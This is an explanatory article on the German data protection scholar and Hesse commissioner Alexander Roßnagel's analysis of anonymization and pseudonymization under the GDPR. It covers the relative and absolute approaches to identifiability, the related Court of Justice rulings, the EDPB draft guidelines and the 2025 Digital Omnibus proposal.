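# Alexander Roßnagel on anonymization and pseudonymization in data protection

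## Personal, pseudonymous and anonymous data

Alexander Roßnagel is a German legal scholar and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. Much of his work concerns the boundary between personal and anonymous data in European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers personal data, meaning information about living people whom someone can identify, but not anonymous data. The regulation therefore stops applying to personal data once an organization anonymizes them, at least for as long as they stay anonymous. Pseudonymization replaces names with codes or other stand-ins, but somebody keeps the means of reversing the step.

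Roßnagel has written about these distinctions since at least 2000. His fullest recent statement is *Anonymisierung personenbezogener Daten und Nutzung anonymer Daten* ("Anonymization of Personal Data and Use of Anonymous Data"), a 2024 article in the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*.

### Roßnagel's career

Roßnagel was born in Mannheim in 1950. IxTheo's library database entry *Roßnagel, Alexander 1950-* lists among his early books one on basic rights and nuclear power plants and another on whether information technology is compatible with the constitution. At the University of Kassel, he held a chair in public law that also covered technology and environmental law, and he led a project group on designing technology that fits the constitution. In 2005 he helped found the university's research center for information systems design. According to the university's profile of him, *Prof.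 Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*, he believes that in a society shaped by technology, people can realize legal aims such as freedom and self-determination only if they also build them into technical systems. This conviction runs through his work.

In 2001 he wrote a report on modernizing German data protection law for the Federal Interior Ministry, together with the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann and Hansjürgen Garstka, then Berlin's data protection commissioner. The three treated anonymity and pseudonymity as goals for the people who design systems. (Heiko Roßnagel, who publishes on identity management, is a different author.)

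The Hessian parliament elected Roßnagel data protection commissioner on 10 December 2020 for an initial five years, according to *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020), a press release from Forum Privatheit, the privacy research consortium whose spokesman he was. He took office on 1 March 2021 and remained in office after the five years ended. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussprotokoll* (2026) records him attending a committee meeting as commissioner on 12 May 2026, and his office's organization chart (HBDI, 2026) still listed him as its head on 20 August 2026.

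Roßnagel's office can impose fines, but it spends far more of its time answering people. In December 2025 he presented his report for 2024 to the state parliament, counting 7,892 written matters, 1,171 written requests for advice and 47 fines totaling 545,000 euros (Hessischer Landtag, *Plenarprotokoll 21/56*, 2025). Hospitals, doctors' practices and pharmacies were among those his staff advised. He also chaired the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities from 16 May to the end of 2024 (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024), and the article on anonymization came out during that time. It is a scholarly article and not legally binding, though deciding such cases is part of his job.

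### Why organizations want their data to count as anonymous

German data protection law rests on the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 December 1983 on a planned national census. The court derived from the constitution a right to informational self-determination, under which individuals may in principle decide who learns what about them and what others do with that information. Parliament may restrict this right for an overriding public interest if a sufficiently clear statute sets out how. The judges also remarked that no data is trivial under automated processing, because its significance depends on what people use it for and what they can combine it with. Roßnagel later made a similar argument about anonymity.

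Roßnagel's (2023) slides for university computing centers, *Datenschutz in Forschung Lehre und Verwaltung*, list three current legal sources of data protection under a heading that describes it as the protection of freedom. Articles 2(1) and 1(1) of the German Basic Law, read together, give the right that the court recognized in 1983. Hesse's constitution has its own version in Article 12a, and Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a right to data protection.

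The GDPR turns this into duties for the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process data and is legally responsible for it. Two of its principles restrict the reuse of data.

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires a controller to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. For example, a hospital records a diagnosis to treat the patient. If it later wants to give that entry to a company that develops scheduling software, it has a new purpose and must justify it. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the controller takes suitable safeguards, but the controller still needs a legal basis and must observe the other principles.

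One of these principles is data minimization, in Article 5(1)(c). A controller may process only personal data that are relevant and necessary for its purpose. To bill for a patient's care, a hospital needs to know the treatment and the insurer, but it probably doesn't need the nurse's notes on how the patient slept. The principle is hard to reconcile with methods that work better with more data, and with the habit of keeping data in case they become useful.

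Roßnagel expects that reusing personal data for a new purpose will usually conflict with purpose limitation, and often with data minimization. Neither principle applies to anonymous data, so any controller may use it for its own purposes, including training AI systems, which he names as a main source of the new demand for data. Controllers therefore have a strong reason to describe their data as anonymous, which gives supervisory authorities an equally strong reason to check whether it is.

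### The legal definitions

Article 4(1) GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. A person is identifiable if others can identify them directly or indirectly, for instance through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or features of their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. A file about an unnamed 94-year-old former mayor with a rare blood disease is therefore personal data if a reader can work out who the mayor is.

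Article 4(5) defines pseudonymization, and it sets conditions that everyday use of the word tends to drop:

- The controller processes personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person "without the use of additional information".
- The controller keeps that additional information, such as a list matching codes to names, separately.
- Technical and organizational measures protect it, so that nobody links the data back to a person.

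A hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the list linking them in the same folder has not pseudonymized the data under the GDPR. In the lecture *Datenschutz und Technik IV*, Marit Hansen (2026), Roßnagel's counterpart in Schleswig-Holstein, describes the additional information needed to identify people, such as this list, as deliberately unavailable, meaning that it exists but the people who work with the data cannot access it.

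Pseudonymized data are not a separate legal category with its own rules. Article 4(5) of the GDPR describes pseudonymization as a way of processing personal data. Recital 26, which explains identifiability, treats pseudonymized data as information about an identifiable person if someone could attribute them to a person with additional information. Hansen writes that the data therefore remain personal for everyone who can make the link. Pseudonymization does lower the risk, since a thief who steals the coded file without the list linking codes to people learns much less from it.

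The GDPR does not define anonymity or anonymization. The only definition Roßnagel finds in EU law is in the 2019 Open Data Directive, where it matters only for determining who pays for anonymizing documents. Recital 26 of the GDPR places anonymous information outside the regulation and describes how to judge whether a person is identifiable.

German state law fills the gap with an older definition, for which Roßnagel cites the data protection acts of ten states. One of his citations is section 2(4) of Hesse's act, whose official edition, HBDI's *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (HDSIG)* (2023), includes an introduction by him. Under this definition, anonymizing means changing personal data so that people can no longer attribute the details to an identified or identifiable person, or can do so only with a disproportionate effort of time, cost and labor. The second alternative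 allows data to count as anonymous even if someone with unlimited money and patience could still identify the person.

The formula reflects what German lawyers have long meant by "anonymous", and Roßnagel adopts it as his own definition. It does not determine which data the GDPR covers, because a state legislature cannot decide the scope of an EU regulation. Roßnagel adds that data can be anonymous without ever having been personal. For example, a sensor that only counts the people passing through a door produces anonymous data from the outset.

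### A hospital's records in three forms

Suppose a hospital holds records on several thousand patients. Each record contains a name, year of birth, sex, diagnosis and dates of stay. The hospital wants a university institute to study how long its patients with heart failure stay in hospital.

The hospital first copies the records, replacing each name with a random code. It stores the key, the list that matches codes to names, in a separate system that only two members of the records department can open. It sends the coded copy to the institute and keeps the key. Later it uses the same records to produce a table showing how many patients of each sex and ten-year age band had each diagnosis. One cell, for example, shows 46 women in their sixties with heart failure.

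| Form of the data | What the hospital can do | What an outsider without the key can do |
|---|---|---|
| Named records | Identify every patient | Identify every patient, on getting hold of the records |
| Coded records | Identify every patient by using the key | Identify nobody from the codes, but perhaps recognize someone from the other details |
| Group totals | Look up who belongs to a group in its own named records | Identify nobody, if the groups are large enough |

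The coded records are personal data for the whole hospital, including a staff doctor who analyzes them without access to the key, because the hospital as a body is the controller and can reverse the coding. Destroying the key would do little to anonymize the records. As long as the named records exist, the hospital can match the two files on year of birth, diagnosis and dates of stay.

Nobody learns anything about a particular woman from the total of 46. The hospital can still find out who the women are, but it does so from its named records, which remain personal data. But if the table shows only one man over ninety with a given diagnosis, a neighbor who knows that he was in the hospital can learn why he was there. Making the table also involves processing personal data, as Hansen notes of anonymization in general, so the GDPR applies to that step even if it does not apply to the result.

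### The relative and absolute approaches

Are the coded records personal data for the institute as well? Lawyers have given two answers, and they differ over whose knowledge counts.

Under the absolute approach, data are personal if anyone can identify the person behind them. The hospital has the key, so the coded records are personal data no matter who holds them. The institute becomes subject to the GDPR when it receives them. It needs a legal basis, must observe purpose limitation and may have to inform the patients, although it does not know who they are.

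Under the relative approach, whether data are personal depends on what a particular holder can find out. The result for the hospital is the same as before. For the institute, it depends on the institute's own means, including knowledge it can obtain from others. If the institute has no access to the key, no right to demand it and nothing to compare the records with, the coded records are anonymous in its hands. If its contract entitles it to ask the hospital for names in certain cases, they are personal data. They may also be personal data if the institute holds an insurer's file with years of birth and dates of stay, since it could match the two files without the key. Whether the GDPR applies to the same records can therefore depend on who holds them.

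The absolute approach gives data a single status that does not change when they change hands, and it takes into account that data leak, get copied and are combined with other data that nobody foresaw. But under this approach very little ever becomes anonymous, because for most records about people someone knows who the person is, and it places duties on holders who pose no threat to anyone. The relative approach ties duties to the ability to do harm, but it makes the law harder to apply. A supervisory authority has to investigate what each recipient knows and can find out, and patients have no easy way of telling which recipients hold data that still count as their personal data.

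The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on a case much like the hospital's. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte, marked with codes that only the Board could link to individuals. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the Board had not told the shareholders about Deloitte. As Hansen summarizes the ruling (case C-413/23 P), the court held that pseudonymized data are not personal data in every case and for every person. It depends on whether the recipient has access to the identifying information, can undo the protective measures, or can identify people by other means, such as comparison with other data or a legal claim against someone who knows more. Under that test, the hospital cannot tell from the coded file alone whether the data are personal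 for the institute. It would also have to know what other data the institute holds and from whom the institute can demand more.

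## Anonymity and pseudonymity as goals of system design

The hospital in the example knew its patients' names before it coded anything. Roßnagel's older argument concerns an earlier stage, when designers decide whether a system needs names at all. He and Andreas Pfitzmann, a co-author of the 2001 report, made this argument in a short chapter written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when critics were saying that data protection hindered efforts to stop terrorists.

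### Deciding whether personal data arise

Roßnagel and Pfitzmann (2002), in *Datenschutz im Internet*, begin with a difference between online and offline dealings. Someone who browses in a bookshop usually leaves no record, while the same behavior on the internet leaves data traces that computers can process immediately. They expected people to move nearly all their economic, social, political and personal dealings online, so the traces would come to cover much of a person's life. Advertising companies and profile traders had already compiled millions of profiles with hundreds of characteristics each, and sold them to anyone who paid. Businesses often used these profiles to decide on services, terms and prices.

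Roßnagel and Pfitzmann argue that once personal data exist somewhere on the internet, the person concerned can no longer control them effectively, let alone get them deleted. Informational self-determination therefore requires that people can decide whether personal data about them are created at all.

This probably goes too far as a general claim. A right to erasure is of some use against a company that the customer knows and a court can reach, but of much less use against someone who bought a copy of the profile from a trader, because the customer doesn't know whom to ask. The argument is strongest for data that spread in this way.

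The authors call for system data protection (*Systemdatenschutz*), in which legal rules ensure that technical and organizational systems can do only the processing the law allows. Designers should avoid using data as far as possible, and otherwise work with data that have no link to a person. One way is to let people act anonymously or under a pseudonym from the start. For example, a news site could sell articles for prepaid credit and never learn who reads them. A shop that delivers parcels can't do this because it needs an address, but it can anonymize or pseudonymize its sales records as early as possible.

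Roßnagel and Pfitzmann add precautionary rules for data that have lost their link to a person. These rules should prevent anyone from unintentionally revealing the people behind anonymous or pseudonymous data, and limit the damage if it happens anyway. The chapter doesn't spell out the measures. But planning to limit damage only makes sense if prevention can fail, so even in 2002 Roßnagel did not assume that anonymous data would stay anonymous.

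Roßnagel and Pfitzmann give two reasons for building data protection into technology instead of relying on statutes. Technology works worldwide, while German law applies only in Germany, and technology companies usually respond to new technical threats much faster than legislatures do. The second reason is weaker, since companies that trade in profiles also learn quickly. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann seem to have seen this problem, because they also wanted to give companies a commercial interest in protecting data. A company that passed a voluntary audit could advertise the fact, and public bodies would prefer certified products when buying.

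### The security objection

Anonymity online also protects people the police are looking for. Some proposals at the time would have banned anonymization, encryption and steganography (hiding a message inside a harmless-looking one), or permitted only methods the authorities could break or control. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann thought such rules would do almost nothing to prevent terrorism and crime, and would even encourage both.

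Offenders would ignore a ban on anonymity tools. The tools are small devices or pieces of software that anyone can import, and some combinations of encryption and steganography leave no sign of their use. Other methods, such as a letter without a return address or a coin-operated telephone, need no computer. Law-abiding people would lose their protection, so criminals could more easily pick out, watch and locate victims, and companies would be more exposed to industrial espionage.

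Roßnagel and Pfitzmann therefore wanted investigators to start with the suspect's own device, where addresses and messages are still in plain text. Investigators could record the device's electromagnetic emissions, or install hardware or software on it to listen in. These far-reaching powers would be limited in time and overseen by courts, data protection commissioners and parliaments. Afterward, authorities would have to evaluate the results, inform the people affected and delete data they no longer needed. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann preferred this to surveillance built into the network because a legislature can limit and correct exceptional powers, while built-in surveillance affects everyone, invites misuse and takes a very long time to undo.

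This is convincing for determined offenders but less so for careless ones, who use whatever their provider offers and might well be easier to trace under a ban. The chapter also does not discuss the risks of the alternative. Software that can secretly open a suspect's device may depend on security flaws that everyone else's devices share.

### Who holds the key

Someone may still be able to identify the person behind a pseudonym, so much depends on who that someone is. Roßnagel and Philip Scholz examined the legal side in a 2000 article in the journal *MultiMedia und Recht*. Roßnagel draws on it repeatedly in an expert opinion on health data, the second half of Dierks and Roßnagel's *Sekundärnutzung von Sozial- und Gesundheitsdaten* (2019), and still cites it in his 2024 article. TMF, a German association for networked medical research, commissioned the opinion.

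The scheme distinguishes anonymization from pseudonymization by whether the person who codes the data can still identify the people in them. Effective anonymization rules this out, while someone who pseudonymizes data keeps an assignment rule (*Zuordnungsregel*), the key in the hospital example. The scheme follows the relative approach, so pseudonymized data are always personal for whoever holds the key but may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot obtain it. Roßnagel also cites the 2000 article for the requirement to store the key separately and securely, which he regards as an unwritten condition of pseudonymization under the old German law.

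According to the opinion, an independent and trustworthy third party, such as a notary, should keep the key if coded data are to count as anonymous for researchers. The third party must not let the researchers see the key, and they must have no legal way to obtain it. Obtaining it in practice must be impossible or require a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor.

Roßnagel also recommends coding data more than once. A hospital replaces patients' names with codes before it hands over the data, and a trustee at the research project then replaces those codes with new ones. Nobody can trace a record to a patient unless the hospital and the trustee cooperate, which they should do only in a few cases fixed in advance, such as when researchers need to contact a patient in the patient's interest. If the project passes the data on, he advises a third round of coding.

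German statutes of the time already contained parts of this program. The Teleservices Data Protection Act of 1997 required online providers to let people use and pay for services anonymously or under a pseudonym, where this was technically possible and reasonable. Providers could compile usage profiles only under pseudonyms and could not merge these profiles with data about the person behind the pseudonym. The Signature Act of 2001 let customers use a pseudonym instead of their name on a certificate for electronic signatures, but the issuer had to disclose their identity to the police and certain other authorities in specified cases.

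The Federal Data Protection Act of 2001 defined pseudonymization as replacing names and other identifying features with a marker, in order to exclude identification or make it much harder. Elsewhere the act mentioned pseudonymization only as an example of how to be sparing with data. Roßnagel takes the "or" in the definition to mean that the legislature recognized that coding sometimes makes data anonymous for the person using them and sometimes only lowers the risk of identification. Peter Schaar, later the federal data protection commissioner, disagreed and took the absolute approach.

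The 2001 report on modernizing data protection law adopted the relative approach, and Roßnagel's opinion cites it for the view that coded data are not personal for a controller who cannot know the key. The 2002 chapter appears to follow the report's outline, which covered more than system data protection. Under that outline, consent would become the main legal basis for processing, with safeguards to keep it voluntary where one side is much more powerful. Industries would regulate themselves within a legal framework, with substitute rules in case they failed. People would learn the conditions of processing before anyone collected their data, helped by software that compared a website's privacy statement with their preferences.

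### Pseudonyms that nobody can link

A pseudonym protects its owner less the more often she uses it. If a woman shops, posts and books travel under one invented name, she builds a single profile, and one slip, such as giving a delivery address, links her real name to all of it. In the 2000s, computer scientists and data protection authorities worked on this problem in a field called identity management. The idea was for people to use different pseudonyms for different dealings, so that a bookshop and a pharmacy could not tell they had the same customer.

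*Verkettung digitaler Identitäten* (Hansen, Hansen et al. 2007), a study for the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, centers on linkability, the possibility of connecting separate pieces of data, such as those about one person. Marit Hansen co-edited the study, and Pfitzmann contributed to it. According to the study, self-determination requires that people can see which links exist or are possible and have at least some control over them.

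A business has no reason to trust a customer who uses a new pseudonym every time. The study's preferred solution is the pseudonymous convertible credential, which lets a user obtain a certificate, such as proof of age, under one pseudonym and present it under another without revealing that both belong to the same person. The system can also provide for sanctions against users who cheat. Hansen and colleagues believed that this technology could change society because it combined accountability with anonymity.

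They were more cautious about how far people could control links in practice. Public authorities often have a legal duty to connect records, and citizens usually cannot stop them. Members of online communities voluntarily publish sensitive details. They also pointed out that even an anonymous profile may contain information that others can use to discriminate against people. For example, a shop that doesn't know its visitors' names can still charge more to those whose behavior suggests they are in a hurry. Roßnagel's scheme does little to address this, because it is based on whether someone can identify the person.

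### Pseudonymization under the GDPR

The 2002 chapter describes pseudonyms that people could choose before any personal data arose. Article 4(5) of the GDPR instead describes pseudonymization as a way for a controller to process personal data it already has. The person concerned need not do anything, or even know about it. Article 25(1) gives pseudonymization as an example of data protection by design, Article 32(1)(a) lists it among the security measures, and Article 89(1) mentions it as a possible safeguard when controllers process data for research, statistics or archives. None of these provisions gives people a right to deal with a controller under a pseudonym.

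In his opinion for TMF, Roßnagel concludes that the GDPR makes pseudonymization more important but does not essentially change its concept, function or legal effects. The old German act gave it only as an example. Borrowing another author's words, Roßnagel calls it the core pillar of technical and organizational data protection under the GDPR. According to a commentary he cites in the same footnote, its importance has increased only slightly.

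He also published an article on the subject in the *Zeitschrift für Datenschutz* in 2018. Gniffke (2020) uses it extensively in *Pseudonymisierung in der DSGVO*, a trainee archivist's paper on what the new rules mean for archives. According to Gniffke, Roßnagel argues that pseudonymization has an anonymizing effect for someone who processes the data without access to the key. If the safeguards do not rule out identification reliably enough, for example when the same organization keeps both the data and the key, pseudonymization in his view merely reduces risk.

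The opinion for TMF, which reflects the law as of March 2018, gives the legal reasoning behind this distinction. Roßnagel sees a contradiction in the regulation. Under Article 4(5), nobody can attribute pseudonymized data to a person without additional information, which suggests that the data are anonymous for a controller who has no way of getting that information, but Recital 26 appears to treat the same data as personal. Roßnagel resolves the conflict by reading a relative clause in the recital as a condition, so that pseudonymized data are personal *if* the controller could attribute them to someone using additional information. He finds support in the Court of Justice's 2016 *Breyer* ruling on IP addresses. At the time, most commentators classed all pseudonymized data as personal.

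Roßnagel treats coded data as non-personal for a recipient without the key only if the data meet the same standard as anonymized data. Locking the key away does not guarantee this. The exception does not cover researchers who may ask the key holder for a name, even if they do so only to clear up an implausible entry.

Even when pseudonymization only reduces the risk, it helps controllers show that their interests outweigh those of the people concerned, or that a new purpose is compatible with the original one. It may also spare them from notifying people after a data breach.

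For research, though, Roßnagel sees pseudonymization as second best. He reads Article 89(1) of the GDPR as requiring researchers to anonymize all personal data where their purpose allows it. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires this only for sensitive categories such as health data, and not where it would conflict with the legitimate interests of the person concerned. In his view, this falls short of the GDPR, which takes precedence.

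Even good pseudonymization does not fully protect people. Roßnagel says they need protection for as long as the key exists, because someone can restore the link between the data and the person. Coded records also usually remain linked to one another. In Gniffke's example of criminal files, a reader who does not know the offender's name can still see that a certain occupation, charge and sentence belong to one person, and can build a profile from them. Gniffke adds that removing names can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Victims of forced sterilization were able to assert their rights because archives had kept authentic and complete files.

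### The European guidelines and TMF's criticism

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's supervisory authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, adopted a draft of its own in January 2025, the *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025). The draft was open for comment until 14 March. On that day TMF submitted a highly critical response, the *Stellungnahme zu den Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), which relies on Roßnagel's opinion.

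One dispute is whether pseudonymized data are personal for recipients who lack the key. In a passage that TMF quotes, the EDPB considers such data personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to a person, even when different parties hold the data and that information. TMF objected that this suggests the absolute approach, which the Court of Justice had already rejected. Six months later, the court's ruling on the Single Resolution Board strengthened TMF's position and with it Roßnagel's.

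The other dispute concerns quasi-identifiers in the rest of the record, details such as age, profession and family status that can identify someone in combination. The EDPB wants controllers to deal with these details, for example by removing them, making them less precise or adding random errors. TMF replies that these are methods of anonymization. Pseudonymization, as TMF understands it, means separating identifying information from the rest of the data and protecting that information, and the remaining data may well still be personal.

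The difference matters in practice to medical researchers because they often don't know in advance what questions they will want to answer. If they use patients' ages to compare age groups, for example, random errors will distort their results, while broad age bands may do no harm. But if they compare the average age of two groups of patients, broad bands may be worse than small errors. TMF fears that researchers who have to degrade their data like this will give up pseudonymization altogether, including the simple and useful step of separating names from the data.

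The EDPB's reading seems closer to the wording of the GDPR than TMF's. Even without his name, the file on the 94-year-old former mayor does not meet the definition in Article 4(5), because a neighbor can recognize him without the key. TMF admits that the definition, taken alone, requires data that are practically anonymous, and it relies on Roßnagel's reading of the whole regulation to avoid that result. But Roßnagel is not entirely consistent. He says that every form of pseudonymization must meet both conditions of Article 4(5), and then that separate and secure storage of the key is enough for the kind that only reduces risk. TMF also commissioned his opinion, so it is not independent support for TMF's view.

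The pseudonymization guidelines may not exist in a final version. The EDPB's list of publications shows their consultation as closed, and the Board was still collecting views on anonymization and pseudonymization at an event on 12 December 2025, according to Steenbruggen's *EDPB Reconsiders Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation After SRB* (2026). In July 2026 the Board adopted separate draft guidelines on anonymization, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and consulted on them until 30 October. The law firm Sidley Austin reports in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the new draft takes the relative approach.

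## Anonymity as a judgment about risk

In his 2024 article, Roßnagel accepts that, technically, nobody can completely rule out re-identification, because the amount of personal data keeps growing and the methods for linking them keep improving. If anonymity required certainty, almost no data about people would qualify, and the two sentences of Recital 26 that exempt anonymous data from the GDPR would be nearly pointless. Roßnagel therefore asks how unlikely identification has to be, and he takes his answer from the two sentences just before the exemption.

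### The argument from Recital 26

Under the recital, anyone assessing whether a person is identifiable has to consider all the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Roßnagel's first premise is that identifiability therefore depends on what somebody can do with the data, given the knowledge available to them, and is not a property of the data themselves. A stranger can't identify anyone from a list of admission and discharge dates, but the head nurse of the ward may recognize half the patients on it.

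Roßnagel next reads the recital as covering only the means people are likely to use, rather than every means they could use. He infers that the assessor should look at the concrete situation and rely on general life experience, not only on what a specialist considers feasible. The legislature thus accepted some remaining risk, but it set no figure and left the acceptable level to practice.

Roßnagel finds a hint about that level in the German text, which uses *nach allgemeinem Ermessen wahrscheinlich* for "reasonably likely". *Ermessen* can mean discretion, which suggests to him that someone has to weigh the harm that identification could do to the person against the restriction that data protection duties place on the controller's fundamental rights. The same small chance of identification might then be acceptable for a file of shoe sizes but not for one of psychiatric diagnoses.

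This is probably the weakest step in the argument. All language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic, and the English "reasonably" doesn't refer to discretion. The German version of the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, used *vernünftigerweise* ("reasonably") in the corresponding passage, and Roßnagel regards the two passages as largely identical. The factors the recital names, which are cost, time and technology, all affect how likely identification is, and none concerns how much harm it would do. Harm may still be relevant as a clue to that likelihood, since people will go to more trouble over data that are worth misusing, but Roßnagel gives it a larger role than this.

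The third premise is that only objective factors count. These include the technology available at the time of processing and foreseeable developments that the controller could actually use. A lack of motivation is irrelevant, so a company that could easily identify its customers from a file can't make the file anonymous by promising that it has no interest in doing so. Roßnagel treats a controller's official task as an objective factor, so it matters if the controller is an intelligence service or a police force.

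He concludes from these premises that anonymity is an attribution (*Zuschreibung*). Calling data anonymous means judging that the risk of identification is negligible for a particular holder, at a particular time and under particular circumstances. If any of these changes, the judgment may change too.

### Four rulings on whose knowledge counts

The recital doesn't specify who the other person is. If it could be anyone in the world, the absolute approach would be correct. Roßnagel turns to four judgments of the Court of Justice for an answer.

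*Breyer* (2016) concerned websites that stored their visitors' IP addresses. A website's operator cannot tell who is behind a dynamic address, which changes from one connection to the next, but the visitor's internet provider can. The court held that the address is personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means to have the visitor identified using the provider's information. The provider's knowledge would not count if the law prohibited identification, or if identification required so much time, money and labor that the risk appeared negligible in practice. This test is close to the old German definition of anonymizing.

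*Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023) concerned vehicle identification numbers, which independent repair shops use to look up a car on the manufacturer's website. The court held that such a number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person, for instance with the registration certificate. Roßnagel concludes from this that a manufacturer discloses personal data if the repair shop can identify the owner, even if the manufacturer cannot.

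*OLAF* (2024) was about a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office described its investigation of a research project without naming the researcher. An investigative journalist had identified the researcher, but the court did not consider this enough to show that the release contained personal data. It relied instead on the details about the project and the institutions behind it, because colleagues in the same field could use them to identify the researcher without disproportionate effort.

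The last case, *IAB Europe* (2024), involved a standard from an online advertising industry association, IAB Europe, for recording whether users accept or refuse tracking. Websites store each user's choice in a string of characters, which advertising companies can combine with an IP address to identify the user. The association could not do this itself and had no access to its members' data, but the court held that the string was personal data for the association if it had a right to demand the identifying information from its members.

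Roßnagel sees a consistent line in these judgments. The court first asks whether the data are personal for the controller. Outsiders' knowledge matters only if the controller can use it, in practice or by legal right, or if the controller discloses the data to them. That explains why the access provider's records counted in *Breyer* and the readers' knowledge counted in *OLAF*.

He also argues from the wording. If the legislature had wanted to include everyone, he writes, it could simply have referred to means that any person uses, without mentioning the controller or another person. This doesn't prove much, because the controller and all other persons together are everyone. The case law supports him better, though *IAB Europe* fits less well than the other cases. Roßnagel notes, citing two commentators, that an abstract possibility of demanding the information seems to have been enough for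 the court, but elsewhere he insists that the risk must be concrete. His own rule about motivation can reconcile the two, since it then doesn't matter that an association has never used its right and doesn't intend to.

### Those who anonymize data and those who use them

The duties in the GDPR restrict controllers, who have fundamental rights of their own, such as freedom of research and freedom to pursue an occupation. Roßnagel considers these restrictions justified only if the controller's processing creates a risk for the people concerned. He therefore distinguishes controllers who anonymize personal data from those who use data that are already anonymous.

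A controller who anonymizes data must consider the knowledge, skills and means of everyone who may process the data afterward. A city that wants to publish its records on an open website has to consider what all internet users know or could find out. If safeguards ensure that only one researcher can use the data and that the data are deleted afterward, only that researcher's knowledge matters. A controller who wants to keep the data for its own use and protect them from outsiders has to check whether it could identify the people itself.

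Users of anonymous data often don't know whether the data were ever personal, and under Roßnagel's test they don't need to. They have to check whether they could link the data to people, either with their own means or with knowledge they can lawfully obtain from others. If they cannot do so under any circumstances, he sees no reason to restrict them.

He illustrates this with two users of the same data. One is a researcher whose own programs analyze the data in a protected room, which the data never leave. The other is a commercial firm that transfers the data abroad and, to build advertising profiles, merges them with personal data it has collected by tracking and scraping or bought from third parties.

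Suppose the hospital removes names and codes from its records but leaves the year of birth, sex, diagnosis and dates of stay. The researcher submits a program and gets back the average length of stay for each age group. She never sees a record, so she has nothing to compare with other information, and the data are anonymous for her. The advertising firm can compare the records with location data from phones. One phone spent the nights from 3 to 11 March at the hospital, and the firm's profile of its owner gives her year of birth as 1958. If only one record fits, the firm knows that she has heart failure, and the data are not anonymous for the firm.

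The hospital cannot treat the two recipients alike either, because as the anonymizer it must consider the firm's tracking data before handing anything over. A file that is anonymous enough for the data room is not anonymous enough for the firm, so sending it to the firm would disclose health data.

Roßnagel chose two extremes, and many recipients fall between them. A university institute might keep the same file on its own server and have no location data, but be able to buy some. Its lack of interest in buying it does not count. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the price, whether the purchase would be lawful, and how well the purchased data match the records. On a strict view of these questions, the relative approach could give nearly the same results as the absolute one.

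The limitation to lawful means is also odd in a judgment about risk, because people who want to misuse data may not care whether their means are lawful. Roßnagel partly allows for this by saying that a legal ban on re-identification can reduce the risk if it comes with deterrent penalties and a realistic chance of detection. He is stricter here than the court in *Breyer*, which mentioned a legal prohibition without adding such conditions.

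### *EDPS v SRB*

The Court of Justice returned to the subject on 4 September 2025, thirteen months after Roßnagel's article appeared, in the case about the coded comments that the Single Resolution Board had passed to Deloitte. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Board had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and it invited them to comment once they had registered with proof of identity.

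Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. He found that the Board should have named Deloitte as a recipient. In April 2023 the EU's General Court annulled his decision because he had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The Court of Justice set this judgment aside and sent the case back to the General Court.

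The Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient such as Deloitte, but it assessed the duty to inform from the Board's position at the time of collection. The Board could identify the people who wrote the comments, so the comments were personal data for the Board, and it had to inform those people of the recipients, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. People need this information when they decide whether to hand over their data, before the data are coded.

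The ruling confirms most of what Roßnagel had argued. The court again held that identifiability depends on a particular holder's means and that a risk is insignificant if identification is prohibited or would take disproportionate effort. His account of the user describes Deloitte's position well.

His account of the controller who anonymizes data fits the Board's case less well. He writes that only the recipient's knowledge counts if safeguards ensure that nobody else can use the data. This could imply that the Board had sent Deloitte anonymous data and so had no recipient of personal data to name, but the Court of Justice has rejected that conclusion for the duty to inform. In the hospital example, if the hospital already plans to share coded records when it admits a patient, it has to mention the recipients, even if the records will be anonymous to them. By the same reasoning, it probably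 also needs a legal basis for sending the records, because they are still personal data for the hospital.

This requires an addition to Roßnagel's scheme but doesn't refute it. He speaks of "at least" two roles, and a sender who keeps the key could be another. He had also written in his opinion for TMF that coded data remain personal for whoever holds the key. The simplest change would be to assess each duty from the position of whoever owes it.

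The 2024 article cites the General Court's judgment in three footnotes, always next to *Breyer* or legal commentary. Two of the citations concern when a controller can draw on other people's knowledge, and the 2025 ruling does not change that point. The third is meant to support the claim that the court considers only the controller's perspective. It refers to a passage in which the General Court adopted Deloitte's perspective, which was right for assessing Deloitte's own duties but wrong for assessing the Board's.

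### The proposed change to the definition of personal data

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write the relative approach into the GDPR. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition in Article 4(1):

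- Information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone merely because somebody can identify that person.
- It is not personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use.
- It does not become personal data for that organization merely because a potential later recipient has the means to identify the person.

A new Article 41a would also have allowed the Commission to set technical criteria for when pseudonymized data are no longer personal for certain organizations.

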